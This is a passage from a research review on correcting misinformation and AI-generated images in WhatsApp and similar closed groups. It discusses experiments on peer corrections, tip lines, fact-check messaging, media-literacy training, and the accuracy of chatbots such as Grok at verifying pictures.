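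The form of the correction probably matters. A reply in a WhatsApp thread is part of the conversation participants are reading, while a comment under one of nine Facebook posts is easier to skip, especially when the survey question is about the post. The subjects also differed. By March 2021, people had heard a year of argument about Covid, so one more comment from a stranger may have added little, while a claim about sports might have been new to them.

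The Indian experiment was also larger. Altay and colleagues had about 330 people per group in each country, which is too few to detect small effects reliably. Neither experiment tested the same claims in both formats, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most. A short reply from a stranger probably helps a little, and large effects are more likely when people pay attention to it.

### Corrections from friends

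Altay and colleagues cite research in which corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users worked about equally well. But members of a family chat also decide whether to pass a correction on to other chats, and who sent it seems to affect that decision.

Pasquetto and colleagues tested this on about 5,700 mobile internet users in India, Pakistan and Nigeria, about half of whom passed the attention checks. They asked each person for the first name of either someone close (a friend or relative) or a casual acquaintance, who either agreed or disagreed with them about politics. Participants then saw a false story that suited their own politics and a correction of it, and were asked to imagine that the person they had named had sent the correction. The correction was a text, an image or a voice message, which made 12 versions in all.

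In *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues, 2022), participants were more willing to pass on a correction from someone close to them than from an acquaintance, and more willing when the sender shared their politics. They were most willing when the sender was both close and like-minded. Pasquetto and colleagues argue that WhatsApp should use these ties to spread existing fact-checks further.

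The evidence is weaker than it seems. The main comparison of close and distant ties used participants' own reports of closeness, which were not randomly assigned. The randomly assigned groups showed the same pattern only among participants who had passed the attention checks. Closeness also helped only when participants already thought the correction was accurate. Everyone saw a correction, so the experiment can't show how much better a friend's correction is than none. Participants were also imagining the message, without the embarrassment a real one might cause.

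In these findings, the most persuasive messenger is a close friend with the same politics, but that friend is likely to find the same rumors believable. People who doubt a political rumor are more often on the other side, and their corrections are less persuasive. A rumor about a damaged bridge should be easier to correct, because political allies have no particular reason to believe it.

In tests in India and Pakistan, corrections sent as voice messages attracted more interest than text or images and lowered belief in the false story more, though in Pakistan the difference in belief was on the edge of statistical significance. Interviewees said that they often send voice messages and can listen while doing other things. A recorded voice may also feel more personal. Images did no better than text, which fits the experiments in which pictures added little to corrections of mistakes about science.

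### When somebody posts the fact-check

The classic study of corrections among real friends is *Rumor Cascades* (2014), in which Adrien Friggeri and colleagues tracked thousands of Facebook rumors that the fact-checking website Snopes had covered. People were more likely to delete a rumor they had reshared if someone commented on it with a link to a Snopes article. But large chains of reshares collected hundreds of these comments and kept spreading.

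The study wasn't a randomized experiment, but both findings are plausible, because a comment reaches only the people who see the copy of the rumor it is attached to. The problem is worse on WhatsApp, where a member who deletes a forwarded picture removes it from one chat but not from the others.

*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* cites a study of public WhatsApp groups during elections in India and Brazil, in which people kept sharing misleading images after fact-checkers had debunked them. Garimella and colleagues think this is mainly because fact-checks don't reach the groups.

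### Tip lines

Fact-checkers can't enter private groups, but members can forward suspect messages to tip lines, which are WhatsApp accounts that several organizations run to check rumors. Much of this material reaches tip lines before it appears in researchers' collections from large public groups, so fact-checkers also get an early view of what is spreading.

A tip line sends its answer to the person who asked, who then has to take it back to the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake picture reaches 100 groups, and in 20 of them a member sends it to a tip line. If fact-checkers answer in time for half of those, and half of the people who get an answer post it in their group, only five of the 100 groups see a correction. So even a good tip line can leave most groups without one. Faster answers would help with only one of the three steps. Interviewees found the last step, posting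 the answer, awkward, though a fact-checker's reply might make it easier by letting the member forward someone else's verdict.

Tip lines also suit widespread rumors better than local ones. If a picture has spread widely, fact-checkers may already have an answer. A picture of a local teenager breaking into a car may reach only a few groups, and a national fact-checking organization has no quick way to find out whether he did it.

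### Fact-checks for six months

Fact-checkers can also send corrections before anyone asks. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* describes a trial with Africa Check, a fact-checking organization. Researchers recruited people through Facebook and sent about 5,400 of them three fact-checks every two weeks for six months. Another 1,900 received none. Some of the 5,400 got a one-sentence verdict and a link for each claim. Others got a four-to-six-minute podcast, a longer podcast, or a longer podcast in which the hosts also sympathized with people whose worries about family might lead them to believe false stories.

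At the end, the researchers asked participants to judge news stories. People who got the short texts were 0.12 standard deviations better at telling true from false than people who received nothing, and those who got the sympathetic podcast were 0.14 standard deviations better. The other podcasts made no clear difference. People in the two successful groups also said they were less likely to share things they had seen on social media, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They didn't check claims more often overall, because they consulted Africa Check more and other sources less.

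These effects are small, but Africa Check hadn't covered the stories in the test, so people had learned something more general than the verdicts. The trial also shows how hard it is to get people to read fact-checks. Most participants could earn more by correctly answering quizzes about the fact-checks, and those who got quizzes on popular culture instead improved little. People clicked only about 11 percent of the links in the texts. Someone who forwards a fact-check to a family chat should therefore put the verdict in the message itself.

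The survey came right after the six months of messages. In *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, Bowles and colleagues (2022) registered a plan to measure the effects about nine months after the messages stopped. The trial sent messages to individuals, which avoids the embarrassment of a public correction but also means that the researchers didn't learn what recipients said in their own groups, or whether other members' beliefs changed.

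### Three weeks without pictures

Researchers can also study pictures in closed groups by having people avoid them. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, from New York University's research center CSMaP, describes an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks and not to open any manually. A few days after the election, all participants answered questions about false rumors and true news from the campaign.

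People without media remembered seeing fewer false rumors, by 0.38 standard deviations, and less of the true news, though that drop was considerably smaller. But on average they were no better at recognizing the rumors as false. People who normally received political content on WhatsApp several times a day improved, while those who rarely received any got worse.

The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that they paid some participants to avoid images and video for four weeks and others to limit WhatsApp to ten minutes a day. In total, 2,220 people completed the study (Ventura, 2025). Both changes reduced participants' exposure to misinformation and political news but didn't affect how accurately they judged headlines. Participants reported feeling better.

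This looks like evidence that pictures on WhatsApp do little to change beliefs, but a change in exposure produces a much smaller change in average belief. Suppose 30 percent of people normally see a rumor and 15 percent see it when they avoid pictures. If seeing it raises belief by 10 points out of 100, then average belief falls by

(0.30 − 0.15) × 10 = 1.5 points

which a study of 700 people would usually miss. A picture could therefore be quite persuasive to those who see it and have no visible effect in this kind of experiment.

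Relying on people's memory is another weakness. In the survey by Pasquetto and colleagues, people claimed to have seen false stories the researchers had invented about as often as false stories that had actually circulated. Random assignment still makes the comparison in Brazil fair, but people who say they remember a rumor may only be noticing that it sounds like others. Neither experiment included corrections, but they show that less exposure to pictures doesn't by itself make people better judges of rumors.

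### A test in real groups

*New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) describes corrections in real settings as largely unexplored. No field experiment seems to have corrected synthetic images inside real private groups, although researchers could find material for one. For *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (2025), Gondwe collected 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups and found AI-generated deepfakes among them.

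Researchers couldn't ethically plant fakes in family chats, but they could recruit one member of each group and wait. When a synthetic picture arrived with a false story, they would randomly tell the member either to post a correction or to do whatever he or she would normally do. Since members so rarely correct one another, most groups in the second condition would get no correction. For dangerous rumors, the researchers would have to correct every group. They would need to measure:

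- belief in the story, separately from belief that the picture is real, within a day and again after two weeks, because the effects of fact-checks largely faded over that time in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*
- the same beliefs in similar groups that the picture never reached, to calculate how much of its influence remains
- who saw the picture, who saw the correction, and who forwarded either of them
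- how the group treated the person who made the correction, and whether he or she would do it again

Everyone in a group sees the same reply, so the researchers would have to randomize whole groups, which takes many more people. Suppose a correction lowers belief by 0.15 standard deviations, about as much as the words "AI-generated" did in one American experiment. Detecting that four times out of five takes about 700 people in each condition if their answers are independent. Members of a group tend to think alike, though. If the correlation between two members' answers is 0.1 and the researchers survey ten members of each group, they need

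1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

times as many people, or about 1,330 in 133 groups per condition. That makes roughly 270 groups in which a fake actually turns up. If one does so in only a tenth of groups during the study, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,700. Garimella and colleagues collected their viral messages from 401.

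## Does training people, or letting them ask an AI, reduce belief in fake images?

Members of closed groups rarely correct one another, so most people have to judge a picture on their own. Training can make them somewhat better at spotting synthetic images, but the benefit fades within weeks and often comes with more distrust of real photographs. Talking to a chatbot works well when its answers are correct, but in a 2026 audit, Grok, the chatbot built into X, was right about pictures and videos only half the time.

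### Warning people that fakes exist

The simplest form of training is a general warning. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in Britain five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Some saw only genuine clips, while the rest saw four genuine clips and a deepfake. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the deepfake were no more likely to notice something odd (32.9 percent) than those who saw only genuine clips (34.1 percent).

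The researchers told another group in advance that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6 percent of them picked the deepfake and no other clip, but nearly half picked more than one. Among those who picked just one, about 40 percent got it right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. So people had some ability to spot the fake, but the warning also led most of them to label a genuine clip as fake.

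Lewis and colleagues cite another experiment in which a general warning about deepfakes made people doubt both real and fake videos. Likewise, Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning lowered belief in a confession by a real actor. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt what they see but doesn't help them tell what is fake.

### Tips on what to look for

Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, tested whether more specific advice avoids this problem. They divided 1,012 Americans into three groups. One read specific tips, which were to look for strange details such as extra fingers, for garbled text, and for a sharp foreground against a blurry background. Another read general tips adapted from Facebook's, which were to be skeptical, to notice strong emotions and to watch for doctored images. The third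 read nothing. Everyone then rated 20 false headlines with AI images and 20 true headlines with real photographs from 0 ("definitely false") to 10 ("definitely true"):

| Tips | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.55 |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.58 |
| Specific | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.78 |

General tips lowered belief in false and true headlines about equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Specific tips did help, but they also lowered belief in true headlines by 0.50 points, about two-thirds as much as they lowered belief in false ones. Only half of the AI images had any of the flaws the tips described. People who read the specific tips also spent about two seconds longer on each headline, so part of the improvement may come from looking more carefully.

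Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five kinds of training. They recruited 1,200 Americans and asked them to judge whether pictures were real or AI-generated, without any headlines. These are the shares of pictures that people judged correctly:

| Training | Fakes | Real photographs | Fakes two weeks later |
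|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips on visual flaws | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| The same tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| A game of finding the flaw | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| An explanation of how image generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

Only the two sets of tips clearly helped people spot fakes. Two weeks later, the people who had read them were still about five points ahead, but that gap could be due to chance. Practice without an explanation of what to look for did not help.

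Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training maintained trust in real images, but their results don't establish this. People who saw the tips with example pictures were four points worse at recognizing real photographs. The true change could plausibly range from a nine-point loss to a one-point gain, and their test for "no harm" was inconclusive.

A four-point loss in accuracy on real photographs matters because most pictures people see are real. Suppose someone sees 1,000 pictures in a month and 100 of them are synthetic. Without training, they would miss 39 fakes and wrongly doubt 144 real photographs, for 183 mistakes. With the illustrated tips, they would miss only 26 fakes but doubt 180 real photographs, for 206 mistakes. By these figures, the tips reduce total mistakes only if more than about 24 percent of the pictures are synthetic. They would suit someone checking dramatic pictures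 from unknown sources better than someone looking through a family chat.

### Training without extra suspicion

One small experiment suggests that training can make people less likely to mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson from an expert. Before the lesson, the analysts judged 72 percent of pictures correctly and called about a third of the real photographs AI-generated. The lesson raised their overall accuracy by 9 percentage points and their accuracy on real photographs by 14.

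The lesson covered many of the same flaws as the written tips, but it also included real photographs with oddities caused by compression or poor focus, and the expert warned the analysts not to rely on any single clue. This may explain why the analysts became less suspicious of real photographs. However, they had also started out more suspicious than Geissler and colleagues' participants, so they had more room to improve.

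With only 32 people, the gain on real photographs could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. The researchers tested the analysts immediately after the training, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement lasted. Families are unlikely to sit through a slide presentation, but anyone giving advice in a group could copy one part of it by showing a strange-looking photograph that is genuine.

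### Why tips about flaws expire

Guo and colleagues warn that their tips may quickly become obsolete, and note that some generators can already produce readable text. All of these experiments used pictures from older generators. When Tan and colleagues tested pictures from two of the strongest newer generators, people did no better than guessing.

As generators improve, looking for flaws becomes less useful but still leads people to reject real photographs. Suppose people see an apparent flaw in 60 percent of synthetic images and 15 percent of real photographs. A flaw is then useful evidence, because it is four times as likely in a synthetic image as in a real one. If better generators reduce the 60 percent to 15, a flaw is no longer evidence, but people who still reject images with apparent flaws will reject 15 percent of real photographs. People may also trust a fake more because they inspected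 it and found no flaw.

### Checking where a picture came from

A reverse image search looks for other copies of a picture online, so it doesn't depend on how well someone made the picture. It suits miscaptioned images like the one in the Bradford stabbing hoax. Visual tips can't catch these because the photographs are real. A synthetic image has no original, but a search may still find a fact-check or the first person who posted it.

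Geissler and colleagues point out that image searches take time and concentration, and that people have to repeat them for every suspicious picture. Kamali and colleagues also cite research by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online to check false stories made people more likely to believe them. One possible reason is that people search using the story's own words and find other pages that repeat it. Someone checking a picture of a collapsed bridge might do better to search for news about the bridge than for the caption.

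Source checking has also been tested less than visual tips on synthetic images. Guo and colleagues' general tips mentioned pictures taken out of context but didn't explain how to trace one. Broader advice on judging news, which includes checking sources, has had mixed results. According to Kamali and colleagues, Facebook's tips improved Americans' discernment by 26.5 percent, but the effect didn't last and didn't appear among people who rarely used social media. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports more favorable results, with improvements that seem to last several weeks.

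In a closed group, the easiest check is to ask the person who posted the picture where they got it. This takes no technical skill and works equally well on synthetic and miscaptioned images, though often it only shows that nobody knows where the picture came from.

### Talking it through with an AI

Unlike a written tip, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for believing something. Earlier research by Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 22 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without using facts against the claim.

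Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this approach on news pictures and also measured whether people learned to judge for themselves. They followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. Each session had three steps:

1. People judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake. Two of them were fake.
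2. They discussed each one with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, could see the picture and searched Google for the headline.
3. They judged new headlines and pictures without help.

The conversations raised accuracy by 21 points on average. People changed their initial answer 81 percent of the time when it was wrong and almost always kept it when it was right.

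Participants did not get better at judging items on their own. At the start of the last session, before talking to the chatbot, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first. That drop could be due to chance, but a substantial improvement is unlikely. Accuracy on the new items shown after each conversation fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes.

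Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot. This is plausible because participants agreed with it more often over the weeks, and 18 of the 67 grew more convinced that it was teaching them. But the study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness might explain the decline. So the evidence that people learned nothing lasting is stronger than the evidence that they got worse.

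The researchers also removed 6 of their original 55 items because the chatbot had misjudged them, so it always argued for the right answer on the remaining items. Outside the experiment, an equally persuasive chatbot could also convince people that a fake image is real.

The chatbot's style may matter too. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes afterward, though slightly worse during the conversation. This result is tentative because it comes from comparing many conversational habits in a small sample, and it needs testing in a new experiment.

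### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many people already use chatbots as fact-checkers. On X, a user can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually gets an answer in about a minute. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites research by Renault and colleagues that counted 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In that research, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a similar figure for Grok, about 54 percent.

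Grok does much worse on pictures than on text. In *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es and the University of Jaén examined its answers about 46 hoaxes and other viral items from the 2026 soccer World Cup. Grok was right in 69 of 72 answers about written claims (96 percent), but only 121 of 245 about images and videos (49 percent). Its most common mistake was failing to notice that material was made or altered with AI. It also gave different verdicts on the same item without any new information, and it did little better once a fact-check was available. When the auditors asked Grok whether something was real, it replied only 38.5 percent of the time.

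A chatbot with this record can still be useful when it calls a picture fake, but its reassurance is worth little. Suppose a picture has a 50 percent chance of being synthetic, and a chatbot recognizes every real photograph but also calls half of the synthetic images real. If it calls this picture real, the chance that the picture is synthetic falls only to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) ≈ 33 percent

Someone who takes the answer as settling the question will believe one fake for every two genuine photographs.

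Other chatbots may do better than Grok. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). One photograph isn't enough to rank them, and Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several chatbots when it asked about fake content, even after publishing its own fact-checks. On general news questions, *NewsBench* (2026) found at least one false claim in 8.9 percent of ChatGPT's answers, 24.6 percent of Gemini's and just over 40 percent of Claude's and Grok's. Those questions didn't involve checking images, and all four companies update their models often.

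A member of a family chat can privately ask a chatbot about a picture without embarrassing the relative who posted it. But as with tip lines, the answer helps the rest of the chat only if the person who asked shares it there.

### Doubting what is true

Any method that makes people more suspicious risks making them dismiss true evidence, which they already do often. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, untrained people called 16 percent of real photographs fake. The intelligence analysts made the same mistake about a third of the time before their lesson, and Adena and colleagues' readers made it 47 percent of the time with an uncredited press photograph. All three studies asked people directly whether pictures were AI-generated, which invites suspicion, so the rates in an ordinary chat are probably lower.

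Wack and Warren measured doubt that people expressed without a researcher asking. They collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a tenth of those that matched their search terms. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4 percent true, so the posts people doubted enough to ask about were about as likely to be accurate as not.

That figure depends on Grok's verdicts. As a check, the researchers had Perplexity assess a sample of the posts. Its verdicts matched about four in five of Grok's, which left the share of true posts at around half. Asking about a post also isn't the same as rejecting it, and about a quarter of the requests seemed rhetorical. Only about 5 percent of requests concerned whether an image or video was authentic, so the share of true posts could be quite different for pictures.

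Few systems confirm accurate information that people doubt. Volunteers on X had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, but X displayed none of them because its rules allow it to show only notes that call a post misleading. A neighborhood group has no such rule. If someone posts a genuine photograph of a flooded road and others suspect AI, a member who has just driven past can confirm the flood. Research that Wack and Warren cite suggests that such confirmations strengthen belief in accurate information.
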